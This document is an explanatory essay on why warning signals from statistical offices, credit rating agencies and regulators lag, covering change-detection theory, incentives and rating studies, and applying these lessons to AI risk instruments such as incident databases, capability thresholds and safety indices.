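# Why institutional warning signals lag, and what that implies for monitoring AI risk

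## Warning signals and the stages at which they can be late

Statistical offices, credit rating agencies and safety regulators watch for dangers that other people cannot easily monitor, but they often announce trouble after it has arrived. The US recession that began in 2007 is an example. A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates American recessions, and the US government publishes no chronology of its own. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) still gave the end of the previous recession, in November 2001, as the economy's latest turning point. Employers shed nearly 1.2 million jobs in the first ten months of 2008 (The Washington Times, 2008) before NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) declared that a recession had begun in December 2007.

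Twelve months is the committee's longest delay in announcing the start of a recession, according to the record in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, which covers six recessions since 1980. The average delay was a little over seven months, and the shortest was four. That shortest delay was for the downturn that started after February 2020, which the committee announced on 8 June 2020, when the recession had already been over since April. The committee's aim is to keep a historical record, not to raise an alarm. It waits "long enough to avoid any doubt", and it has not changed a date since its creation in 1978.

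### The stages of delay

A warning signal is a public statement or measure by which an institution indicates that a danger has risen, such as a downgrade, a revised statistic or a recall. Judging whether a signal is late requires distinguishing five moments: when the danger begins, when it becomes detectable, when the institution recognises it, when the institution publishes what it has recognised, and when somebody acts. A danger is detectable once it leaves traces that a competent observer with access to them could find. Detection lag is the time from the start of the danger to the institution's recognition of it. Publication lag runs from recognition to the public signal, and action lag from the signal to a measure that reduces the danger. An institution can be asked to account only for the part of the detection lag that falls after the danger became detectable.

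Public health officials have a detailed version of this sequence. Their "7-1-7" target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the early response. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Milestone Dates Reference Guide* (2024) shows how much judgement goes into each date. An outbreak of a disease not normally present in a country, such as Ebola, emerges on the day the first linked patient has a symptom. Where malaria is endemic, an outbreak emerges when new cases pass a threshold fixed in advance. Detection is the first time anyone records a suspicion, even before laboratory confirmation. In one of the guide's examples, measles spreads for three weeks without anyone adding up the cases, until a local newspaper reports a cluster of deaths and an analyst at the national institute notes the report. The date of the analyst's note counts as detection,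 although the outbreak was detectable earlier.

Two further details apply in other fields. In the guide, notification means telling the authority responsible for action, which is separate from telling the public. Investigators often do not know the date of emergence when they first detect an outbreak, and may revise it to an earlier date as they find earlier cases. The measured detection lag can therefore grow even after the outbreak is over.

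Lead time is how long before the harm a signal appears, and it is negative when the signal comes after the harm. A false alarm is a signal that is not followed by the harm it warned of. A missed event is a harm with no signal before it. The last two definitions need a time window. If an agency downgrades a company in 2020 and the company defaults in 2027, one analyst might count the downgrade as a warning, while another might count it as a false alarm followed by an unrelated default. A successful warning can also look like a false alarm, because if a regulator steps in and the bank survives, the record shows a signal with no failure after it.

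An invented lender shows how much depends on the interval.

| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | The lender starts making loans that many borrowers cannot repay | Danger begins |
| 1 September 2024 | Missed payments start to show in its loan records | Danger becomes detectable |
| 1 December 2024 | Examiners conclude, in a confidential finding, that the lender is unsound | Recognition |
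| 1 February 2025 | The lender's share price halves | Market reaction |
| 1 March 2025 | The regulator publishes an order against the lender | Publication |
| 1 June 2025 | The regulator bars the lender from taking new deposits | Action |
| 1 September 2025 | The lender fails and depositors lose money | Harm |

The detection lag here is nine months, six of which passed before the records contained any evidence of the problem. The publication lag and the action lag are three months each. The same dates give different answers about how late the warning was, depending on which events are compared. A critic who counts from the first bad loan will call the public order a year late, while the regulator can correctly say that it gave depositors six months' lead time. Shareholders had lost half their money a month before the order, so their lead time was minus one month. Someone who cares only whether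 the warning did any good would count the three months between the ban on new deposits and the failure, since nothing earlier reduced the danger.

### Ratings, statistics and regulatory action

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a company or government is to pay its debts, usually on a letter scale from AAA down to D. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns investors in its *Updated Investor Bulletin* that many agencies, including the largest, are paid by the borrowers they rate. Ten agencies were registered with the SEC in March 2024, and three of them (S&P, Moody's and Fitch) earned 91% of the revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Investors use ratings to compare bonds, and regulators have also relied on them. In 1975 the SEC began using them to enforce its rule on how much capital brokers must hold.

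Official statistics describe a country's economy, population, society and environment. A national statistical office or another body designated by law normally produces them for governments, businesses, researchers and the public. Under the international principles in the UN Statistics Division's *Handbook on Management and Organization of National Statistical Systems* (2025), statisticians should announce release dates in advance and give all users access at the same time. Official statistics therefore come out on scheduled dates, regardless of what is happening in the economy.

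Regulators take supervisory and safety actions, such as issuing an order to a bank, recalling a car or withdrawing a medicine. Firms must respond to these actions, and customers, drivers and patients rely on them, often without knowing it. Much bank supervision never becomes public. Examiners at the US central bank write up a serious deficiency as a "matter requiring attention" and send it in confidence to the bank's managers and directors. The ratings they give banks are also confidential. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* reports that 457 such matters were outstanding at large institutions at the end of 2025, but outsiders cannot learn which banks they concern. Because examiners can recognize a problem without making it public, a researcher who has only the public enforcement orders will overstate how long the examiners took to notice it.

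### The instruments for watching AI

An incident database is a collection of reported harms or near-harms involving AI systems. The AI Incident Database is run by a non-profit group called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone may submit a report, and editors decide what to admit; a typical entry might concern a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person. Engineers, product developers and policy researchers consult the database to avoid repeating other people's failures. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects its cases from the news instead. Software gathers articles, and language models sort them into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes running this process daily on events one to four days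 old, which adds little delay to the time the press took to find the story. The OECD says its cases are probably only a subset of what happens. Because an incident is recorded after the harm occurs, the record can only warn of later harms.

Capability thresholds can provide earlier warning. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Developers set out these levels, along with the related tests and responses, in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve such policies and finds thresholds in nine. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential.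 If a developer announces that a model has reached a threshold, the announcement is a warning signal about something the model could do, and it may come before anyone is harmed. Lawmakers also rely on thresholds. In California, for example, Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess them.

Indices and expert reports are further removed from any single model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies twice a year on their safety practices, with the stated aim of putting reputational pressure on them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers assigned the summer 2026 grades across 37 indicators. They worked largely from public policies, research and reporting, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Reviewers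 who rely on public documents learn of changes only after the companies publish them. More officials and journalists read broader surveys of the field, such as the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which concluded that the infrastructure for responsible AI is not keeping pace with deployment.

The experience of banks and statistical offices bears on these AI instruments only if two conditions hold, and each needs its own evidence. First, delay must appear across institutions and across ways of measuring it, not just in the notorious cases that people remember because the warning failed. Second, the causes of delay must also exist in AI monitoring. If rating agencies are slow only because borrowers pay them, we can infer little about a database that volunteers help to fill, but we can infer much more if they are slow because any careful observer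 waits for confirmation.

### Choosing a ground truth

To measure how late a signal was, a researcher has to choose a date on which the danger was present, called the ground truth. This choice can change the measured delay, as the NBER's December 2008 announcement of a recession shows. Employment peaked in December 2007 according to employers and a month earlier according to households, while industrial production peaked in January 2008 and manufacturing and trade sales in June 2008. The announcement was therefore between six and thirteen months late, depending on the series. In *The business cycle dating process*, Hall, who chaired the NBER's committee for 46 years, called this the basic problem of dating a cycle: "different cyclical indicators have different turning points". Under the popular rule that a recession means two consecutive quarters of falling output, there had not yet been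 a recession by 1 December 2008, so on that day the announcement would have counted as early.

People often judge early statistics against later revised figures, which is reasonable because the revisions rest on fuller data. But nobody had that data at the time, so a first estimate that differs from the final one may still have been the best reading of the returns then available. Further revisions can also change the figure used as the benchmark.

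Researchers can judge whether a credit rating changed late by comparing it with market prices, which change by the minute and so provide a date for almost any development. But a bond's price also falls when buyers become scarce or interest rates rise, and ratings aren't meant to measure either. Some agencies also deliberately use a longer horizon to keep their ratings stable. Measured against prices, such an agency will look late even when it does exactly what it promised, and it will get no credit for having kept a rating unchanged when the price fell and then recovered.

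A default seems a firmer choice because it has a definite date, but it comes at the very end of a decline, so even a downgrade the week before counts as early. A government may also rescue a failing borrower, in which case the data show no default. Nor does one default prove a rating wrong, since ratings mainly rank borrowers by risk and even AAA debt sometimes defaults. The SEC tells investors that there is no standard or agreed method of measuring how accurate ratings are.

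AI monitoring has no event as definite as a default to measure from. Editors of the AI Incident Database accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows as new cases arrive, so a rise in the count can reflect a change in the rules. It is even harder to date when a model crosses a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Three months later it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat more closely. After a revision like this, an unchanged model could in principle fall below the threshold in April and above it in June, so anyone measuring how late the warning came would first have to decide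 which version of the policy to use.

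## Theory: why careful observers report late

Careful observers may report late because their data are noisy, or because a false alarm would harm them more than a late one. Warnings may also lag because other people refuse to act on a signal unless it is hard to dispute, or because the people under observation change their behaviour once a signal has consequences. Each explanation holds only under certain conditions and points to a different remedy.

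### Noisy data

The number of borrowers who miss a payment varies from month to month, even in a healthy economy. When the number is high, an analyst has to decide whether lending has become more dangerous or it was just a bad month. Waiting for more data makes the answer more certain but delays the warning. Statisticians call this the quickest detection problem, where the goal is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after a change while keeping false alarms rare.

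The standard method comes from factory quality control. Early inspectors compared each measurement with fixed limits and ignored the measurements before it, which can make small changes very slow to find, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection*. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead. His procedure is known as CUSUM, for cumulative sum. For a quantity that becomes dangerous when it rises, it works like this:

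1. Express each new reading as its distance above or below the normal average, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings usually scatter).
2. Subtract a reference value, normally half the size of the shift the analyst wants to catch.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total passes a limit fixed in advance.

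The subtraction makes the total tend to fall while nothing is wrong and rise after a shift. Without the reset, a long run of good months would lower the total so far that it would take more bad months to trigger the alarm.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lectures, gives an example in which the average rises slightly after the tenth sample. The reference value is 0.25, and the limit is 5.597, which allows one false alarm per 200 samples on average. By chance, the CUSUM total is already 1.57 when the change comes. The next three readings are 2.09, 0.99 and 2.90, which raise the total to 3.40, 4.14 and 6.79, so the alarm sounds at the third sample after the change. A chart based on single readings misses the change. But this early detection was lucky, because all three readings were unusually high. For a shift this small, the lectures' approximation gives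 an average wait of about 22 samples.

Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. How much slower is the subject of a theory that began with Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. Lorden judged each procedure by its average delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable date for the change and the least favourable run of data before it. When false alarms are very rare, the smallest delay that any procedure can achieve is about

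ln(G) / I

where G is the average number of observations between false alarms when nothing has changed, ln is the natural logarithm, and I is the information in each observation. More exactly, I is the average amount by which one observation made after the change raises the logarithm of the odds that a change has happened. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives a simple reason for the formula: an observer who can afford only one false alarm in G observations must collect ln(G) units of evidence before stopping, and each observation supplies I of them. CUSUM reaches this limit. The limit also applies to a milder measure of delay that averages over the earlier data, according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026).

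For readings that follow a bell curve, a shift of d standard deviations gives I = d²/2. Suppose an agency has monthly data and can tolerate one false alarm per 100 months. A shift of one standard deviation gives I = 0.5, and since ln(100) is 4.6, the formula gives a delay of about 9 months. Because I depends on the square of d, a shift half that size gives I = 0.125 and a delay of about 37 months, four times as long.

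However, an agency cannot cite those two numbers as the best anyone could do, because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and one per 100 months is too frequent. The CUSUM delays below follow from the limits and the approximation in Bourazas' lectures.

| Average months between false alarms | Shift of one standard deviation: formula | Shift of one standard deviation: CUSUM | Shift of half a standard deviation: formula | Shift of half a standard deviation: CUSUM |
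|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 months | 5 months | 31 months | 11 months |
| 100 | 9 months | 6 months | 37 months | 15 months |
| 1,000 | 14 months | 10 months | 55 months | 31 months |

The formula does better at predicting how much delay extra reliability adds. It implies that making false alarms ten times rarer should add 4.6 months to the delay for the larger shift and 18 months for the smaller one. The CUSUM delays grow by about 4 and 16 months. Extra reliability therefore adds fairly little delay when a danger shows up clearly, but a great deal when it is faint. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) makes the same point about monitoring markets. Veeravalli and Banerjee give an extreme example, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. Nobody could see it on a graph, and a good procedure took around 500 observations to find it, which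 would be more than 40 years of monthly data.

This argument excuses only the delay caused by data the institution had to use. Better data raise I and shorten the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, which studies how to detect when a language model starts making things up, estimates that each token (a word or piece of a word) carries about 3.5 units of information. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula then gives a delay of little more than one token. If a rating agency or regulator could have bought daily payment records but relied on quarterly accounts, noise does not explain the extra delay.

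The theory also assumes that the observer knows what normal and abnormal data look like, and that each observation is independent of the last. Economic figures are rarely independent, since one bad month tends to follow another. In one of Bourazas' examples, moderate persistence causes a false alarm every 38 observations instead of every 200. To get back to 200, an analyst has to raise the limit and wait longer. Prior knowledge can shorten the wait. If the analyst in the example of the smaller shift knew that the danger had a 10% chance of starting in any given month, Veeravalli and Banerjee's approximation implies that the wait would fall by almost half.

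### Blame, reputation and fees

Suppose an official believes that a danger has begun with probability p. A false alarm does damage F, and silence does damage M if the danger is real. Warning is better once pM exceeds (1 − p)F, which happens when p passes F/(F + M). If silence does nine times as much damage to the public as a false alarm, the official should warn once the probability passes 10%.

The official's own incentives may be quite different. Newspapers and angry firms can blame a false alarm on the one official who raised it. If the warning is late, everybody else was probably late too, so the blame is shared. An official who expects three times as much blame for a false alarm as for a late warning will wait until the probability reaches 75%. Moving from 10% to 75% multiplies the odds by 27, and ln(27) is 3.3. If each month's data carry 0.5 units of information, waiting for the higher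 probability adds between six and seven months to the delay. With the fainter shift it adds more than two years, so the same fear of blame causes a longer delay when the data are noisier.

This explanation depends on how people assign blame, which can change. An official whose predecessor lost the job for missing a crisis has reason to warn too early. The explanation also applies only where officials can choose when to warn, which they can't do if a rule requires publication at a fixed level. Some cautious bodies face little blame for warning too early or too late. The NBER committee is one of them because it writes for the historical record, so its delays are poor evidence about fear of blame.

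Concern for reputation can also make observers copy each other. In a 1990 model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, able managers tend to see the same truth while poor ones see only noise, so outsiders take agreement as a sign of ability. A forecaster who is wrong alone therefore looks less competent than one who is wrong along with everyone else. Forecasters can then have good reason to keep quiet about a danger even when their own evidence suggests it is real.

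Observers who don't care about their reputations may still herd if they learn from each other's verdicts. Suppose that several analysts report in turn on a bank that is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that each has private evidence that is right two times in three. The first two call it sound. A third analyst whose own evidence suggests trouble has two readings for soundness and one for trouble, so the probability of trouble is one in three. The third analyst therefore also calls the bank sound, and everyone after that faces the same calculation. Economists call this an information cascade. If the bank is in fact unsound, the evidence will mislead both of the first two analysts one time in nine, and after that a hundred more favourable reports would add no information. The cascade breaks down if analysts publish their evidence along with their verdicts, if they report without seeing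 each other's work, or if one of them has much better data.

Fees from borrowers give credit rating agencies a further reason to wait. A downgrade may lose the agency a client this year, while an outdated rating does it no harm unless the borrower gets into visible trouble and investors hold the agency responsible. The temptation to wait should be greatest with large clients who bring repeat business, and in good times, when defaults seem far off. It should be weaker if unhappy borrowers have few other agencies to turn to, as in the United States, or if investors can check ratings quickly. This explanation is easier to test because fees give an agency a reason to delay downgrades but not upgrades, while noisy data delay both.

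### Signals as permission to act

An official signal gives people both information and a reason to act that they can defend to others. Eliezer Yudkowsky based an argument on the second of these in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

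Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students seated with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky explains that people do not want to look frightened, so they stay outwardly calm and watch the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. But an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks frightened by leaving.

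Yudkowsky argues that no event before AGI will work in this way, because people will be able to dispute every sign. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. By his account, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Researchers judge how far off a goal is by how hard their work feels, although better tools may soon make the same work easy. And when a machine masters a task, people can decide that the task was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky himself mostly concludes this about chess, where the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In a survey he cites, 352 AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every occupation within 121 years, but within only 44 years when they were asked about tasks instead. He thought this showed that they had no real model of progress.

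MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that people who wait for a clear sign are choosing not to act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agrees that fear of looking frightened makes people less cautious. But she disagrees that they need an alarm before they can act, and doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. Grace thinks alarms mostly help by waking people who are asleep, by giving people who are already worried something to point to besides a hunch, and, in schools and dormitories, by having the backing of an authority who will be annoyed if nobody leaves.

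For larger dangers, Grace describes concern building in steps. A few people worry early and accept some embarrassment, others look into it, and the worry spreads or fades. She knows of no single alarm about ozone depletion, although a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted several countries to ban the gases responsible. She also knows of none about the early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, where some scientists opposed restrictions to the end.

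Neither side has strong evidence. Yudkowsky generalizes from an experiment on small groups in a single room to a whole research field over decades. Grace relies partly on a month of social media posts about ignored alarms and on a quick reading of the history. Her examples show that societies can respond without an alarm, but not how much sooner they would have responded with one. A reader commenting on *Beyond fire alarms*, the copy of Grace's essay on the discussion site LessWrong, raises the related objection that alarms may be rare for most dangers and their absence may still do a lot of harm.

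Both essays bear on why official signals are late. If people will act only on a signal that nobody can reasonably dispute, the institution has to gather enough evidence to settle reasonable doubts, which takes longer than gathering enough to justify a precaution. A signal does not need overwhelming evidence if people have agreed in advance how to respond to it. Fire alarms are often wrong, but they can still empty a building because people decided beforehand what to do when one rings. Grace similarly writes that alarms are things people build. Someone who writes a cautious policy long before any emergency does not look frightened, so embarrassment has little effect on the policy. Grace adds that an authority with such a policy would not necessarily judge the danger any better.

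This explanation applies only where people need others to join them or give permission before they act. A shareholder who is worried about a bank can sell quietly without explaining why, but a supervisor who closes the bank has to defend the decision to its owners, to politicians and perhaps in court. This difference alone could make market prices move before officials act, even if traders and supervisors had the same information.

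### Signals that change behaviour

When a signal brings penalties, the people it concerns try to avoid setting it off. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and it is usually simplified to say that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

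Suppose supervisors penalise any bank with more than 5% of its loans in arrears. A bank at 4.9% can lend its struggling borrowers the money for their next payments. The published figure then stays under 5% while the share of borrowers who cannot repay climbs to 9%. The supervisors find out when the bank can no longer afford the new loans, and by then the losses are larger. More sensitive statistics would not help, because the bank is managing the number they measure.

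Goodhart's law is weaker when the only practical way to improve the number is to reduce the danger, when supervisors compare the number with others that the bank cannot easily control, or when nothing depends on the number. In the last case the number may be more accurate, but only because no one acts on it, which also means it doesn't protect anyone.

Successful warnings cause a different problem, because a warning that prevents a failure later looks like a false alarm. Suppose a regulator issues 20 warnings, of which 10 concern banks that really would have failed. Prompt action saves eight of the ten. The record then shows 20 warnings and two failures, so 18 of the warnings look like false alarms when only 10 were. A regulator who takes the record at face value will demand more evidence next time and warn later, and this pressure to delay grows with the number of failures its warnings have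 prevented.

The opposite error is possible too. A downgrade can frighten lenders, raise a borrower's interest costs and push it into a default it would otherwise have avoided. The downgrade then looks more accurate than it was. To correct either error, a researcher needs to estimate what would have happened without the warning, for example by studying similar banks in a country where the authorities had the same evidence but did nothing. If a warning had no effect on anyone, the record can be read as it stands.

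### Delay when a danger grows

A delay matters more when the danger is growing faster. If a quantity doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a delay of L months. With a doubling time of two years, it grows by 19% in six months. AI models' time horizon is the length of task they complete successfully half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months, and by a factor of about 18 over the 15-month delay in detecting a faint shift in monthly data. Time horizon measures ability, and harm need not grow in proportion to it. But a six-month-old assessment would describe models with less than a third of the current time horizon.

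Fast growth also makes a danger easier to see, so the warning comes sooner, but the danger is still larger by then. Take again a shift that starts at half a standard deviation, and an observer who accepts one false alarm per 100 months. If the shift stays the same size, the rough formula gives a delay of 37 months. If it doubles every two years, and the observer knows to look for that pattern, enough evidence accumulates in about 20 months, when the shift is 1.8 times its original size. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the delay is only about eight months, but the shift is by then about four times its original size.

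That helps only if the observer is measuring something that grows with the danger. It also doesn't shorten delays that are unrelated to evidence, such as a quarterly publication schedule, a legal review or a committee that meets twice a year. These take as long for a fast danger as for a slow one, so they make up more of the total delay as growth speeds up.

Theory alone cannot identify which cause dominates in a particular institution. If a rating agency downgrades a company nine months after its troubles began, the delay could be due to noisy accounts, the agency's wish to keep a valuable client, its fear of being alone in its judgment, or the company hiding its losses. Even a rule that closely fitted the agency's past rating changes would describe how long it waits without explaining why.

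The explanations predict somewhat different patterns. If the cause is noise, good and bad news alike should be delayed, and better data should shorten the delay. If the cause is fear of blame, the delay should depend on who will be criticised. If an institution is waiting until its signal is beyond dispute, its private files should show that it recognised the danger well before it told the public. Managed indicators should look healthy and then collapse suddenly. But the patterns overlap, since fees and fear of blame can both delay bad news in particular. Outsiders also seldom see the private files.

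## Credit ratings compared with market prices and default models

Researchers can test these explanations on credit ratings, because agencies have rated thousands of companies for decades. Many of those companies also have traded shares or bonds, whose prices provide other measures of risk to compare with the ratings.

Some of the delay is deliberate, because agencies aim to produce through-the-cycle ratings, which leave out temporary changes in a borrower's financial health. A point-in-time measure uses all current information, including temporary changes. If a carmaker's profits collapse in a recession and analysts expect them to recover, a point-in-time measure should worsen at once, while the through-the-cycle rating should stay the same. It is hard to find out how much of the delay comes from rating through the cycle.

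### A rule that describes how ratings move

Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness*, used S&P's company ratings from 1981 to 2001 to estimate the delay. For a point-in-time benchmark, they built statistical scores from six facts about each company: its working capital, retained earnings and operating profit (each relative to its assets), the market value of its shares relative to its debts, its size, and the years since its first rating. One score estimated the risk of default within a year, and another the risk within six years. A third combined the same facts to match S&P's ratings as closely as possible.

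At the end of each quarter, Altman and Rijken ranked the companies by each score and assigned each rating, such as AA or BBB, to as many companies as S&P had. The score-based ratings could therefore differ from S&P's on which companies were riskiest, but not on the overall level of risk.

The weights in the scores support the agencies' account of their method. The market value of shares relative to debts has 41% of the weight in the one-year score, but only 20% in the score that imitates S&P's ratings. Retained earnings, which build up over many years, have less than 1% of the weight in the one-year score and 25% in the imitation.

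But a long-term outlook does not explain why ratings change so seldom. In an average quarter, S&P changed 5.6% of its ratings, while grades from the imitation score changed in 27% of cases and grades from the one-year score in about 40%. Altman and Rijken attributed the difference between 5.6% and 27% to caution about changing a rating at all, and looked for a simple rule that would reproduce it. In the best-fitting version, a rating changes only when the company's credit quality is more than 1.8 notches from the average for its grade. (A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A−.) A downgrade then closes 70% of the gap, and an upgrade closes 60%. The agencies had disclosed no such rule, but when it is applied to the imitation grades, they change in 5.4% of quarters, close to S&P's rate.

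Suppose a company loses half a notch of credit quality every quarter.

| Quarter | Total decline (notches) | Gap between rating and credit quality | Downgrade | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | None | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | None | 1.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 | None | 1.6 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

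The first downgrade comes in the fourth quarter and covers 1.4 of the 2.0 notches lost. The next comes only three quarters later because the first left 0.6 notches uncorrected. Real ratings change by whole notches, so the fractions are best read as averages over many companies.

The same rule can leave a rating wrong indefinitely. A company that drops 1.5 notches in credit quality and stays there never gets a downgrade. One that drops five notches overnight gets an immediate cut of 3.5, and the remaining 1.5 is too small to cause another. But when a company drops 1.5 notches and recovers within a year, the rule spares its investors a downgrade and then an upgrade back to the same rating.

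Closing only part of the gap also makes later rating changes predictable. In the two years after a downgrade, S&P's ratings drifted down by about another 0.3 notches on average, while the point-in-time grades had almost no drift beyond the first few months. If S&P's analysts already thought a larger cut was justified, the delay in making the rest of the cut is publication lag, not detection lag.

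### What the caution costs

For each rating change, Altman and Rijken looked at how the scores had moved in the two years before and after it. They compared when a score had made half of its move with when S&P acted. S&P lagged the one-year score by 0.56 years on downgrades and 0.79 years on upgrades.

They also used the accuracy ratio to test how well ratings and scores predicted defaults. The ratio is higher when the companies that later default are more concentrated at the bottom of the ranking. A random ranking gets 0%, and one that puts every future defaulter at the bottom gets 100%. The table below splits S&P's differences from the point-in-time scores into three parts. The last, information, covers what S&P's analysts gained from private data and closer study.

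| Source of the difference | Downgrades | Upgrades | Predicting defaults within one year | Predicting defaults within six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term outlook | 4 months later | 2 months later | −4 points | −0.5 points |
| Caution about changing ratings | 5 months later | 7 months later | −4 points | −2 points |
| Information | 2 months earlier | No real difference | +2 points | +3.5 points |
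| Total | 7 months later | 9 months later | −6 points | +1 point |

S&P's analysts had information that the scores did not capture, and they were quicker to spot companies in decline, perhaps because they watched weak companies more closely. The rating method more than cancelled that advantage. The loss of six points over one year is far too large to be due to chance. The gain of one point over six years is smaller than its standard error, so it is safer to say that ratings and scores did about equally well over that period.

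Credit ratings and bankruptcy scores make different mistakes, so combining them improves accuracy. Altman and Rijken averaged each company's S&P rating with a grade from a one-year bankruptcy score, which they estimated on data from 1970 to 1980 to avoid hindsight. Over three years, the combined rating had an accuracy ratio of 75.9%, compared with 73.0% for S&P alone and 72.6% for the score alone.

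The estimate of the delay is biased in favour of the scores because it starts from rating changes that S&P made and looks backwards. It leaves out cases where a company's score fell and then recovered while S&P rightly left the rating alone. Even among the companies that S&P downgraded, the one-year score fell too far and then regained about 15% of its total move over the next two years. An investor who had acted on every fall in the score would have had about seven months' more warning of the real declines, but also many false alarms.

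### Whether agencies can tell temporary trouble from lasting trouble

In *Can rating agencies look through the cycle?*, Löffler tested whether agencies have the skill they claim. A sceptic could say that "through the cycle" is a marketing phrase for reviewing ratings rarely to save money. Löffler used Moody's ratings from 1982 to 2005 and market-based estimates of each company's chance of defaulting within a year. The estimates move with the share price because they come from a model that assumes shareholders will walk away once the company is worth less than it owes.

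If analysts can recognise temporary trouble, then when a company's rating is better than its market-based default estimate suggests, that estimate should later improve. Löffler found this pattern. Among companies with the same current estimate and recent trend, a rating one notch worse was associated with a default estimate about 6% higher after one year and almost 12% higher after three.

But an out-of-date rating could pass this test by accident. Market estimates tend to return to their long-run level, and an old rating may simply reflect what that level used to be. Löffler therefore ran a stricter test, which split each company's estimates into a trend and temporary swings. To do this he used data from before and after each date, although no analyst could have had the later data at the time. He then checked whether rating changes helped to identify the trend after controlling for the information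 in past estimates. They did under three of his four methods of estimating the trend, but the effect was at most half as large as without that control. The agencies appear to have some foresight, though less than the simpler test suggests.

Löffler seems to disagree with Altman and Rijken about why ratings are so stable. Of the companies that Moody's rated Baa, 90% were still rated Baa a year later. When Löffler graded companies by their current market estimates, only 59% stayed in the equivalent group, compared with 89% when he used the smoothest version of the trend. This suggests that the long-term outlook could be enough to explain the stability, whereas Altman and Rijken found that caution contributed far more.

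The disagreement may come from using data from after each date. Someone who already knows next year's figures can draw a smooth trend immediately, but an analyst has to wait to see whether a decline lasts. If so, the 1.8-notch threshold partly makes up for not knowing the future, much like the limit in the CUSUM procedure, which an observer raises to avoid false alarms. But the lack of later data would not justify closing only 70% of the gap once the analyst is convinced.

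### Market prices before and after downgrades

Market prices give a more direct comparison than statistical scores because investors put their own money behind them. Many studies use credit default swaps, contracts in which a buyer pays a regular fee and is compensated if a borrower defaults. The fee, called the spread, rises when traders become more worried about default. In an event study, researchers treat the date of each downgrade as day zero, then average the spreads across many downgrades for the days before and after. *The relationship between credit default swap spreads, bond yields, and credit rating announcements* (Hull, Predescu and White, 2004), an early study of this kind, found that swap traders anticipated downgrades to some extent.

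Credit default swaps also seem to reduce how much new information a downgrade gives investors. *Are Credit Ratings Still Relevant?* (Chava, Ganduri and Ornthanalai, 2012) examined rating changes from 1998 to 2007 and found that a company's shares reacted significantly less to a downgrade once swaps on its debt had started trading. But Binici, Hutchison and Miao (2020) studied swaps on government debt and found that rating announcements still gave traders various kinds of information.

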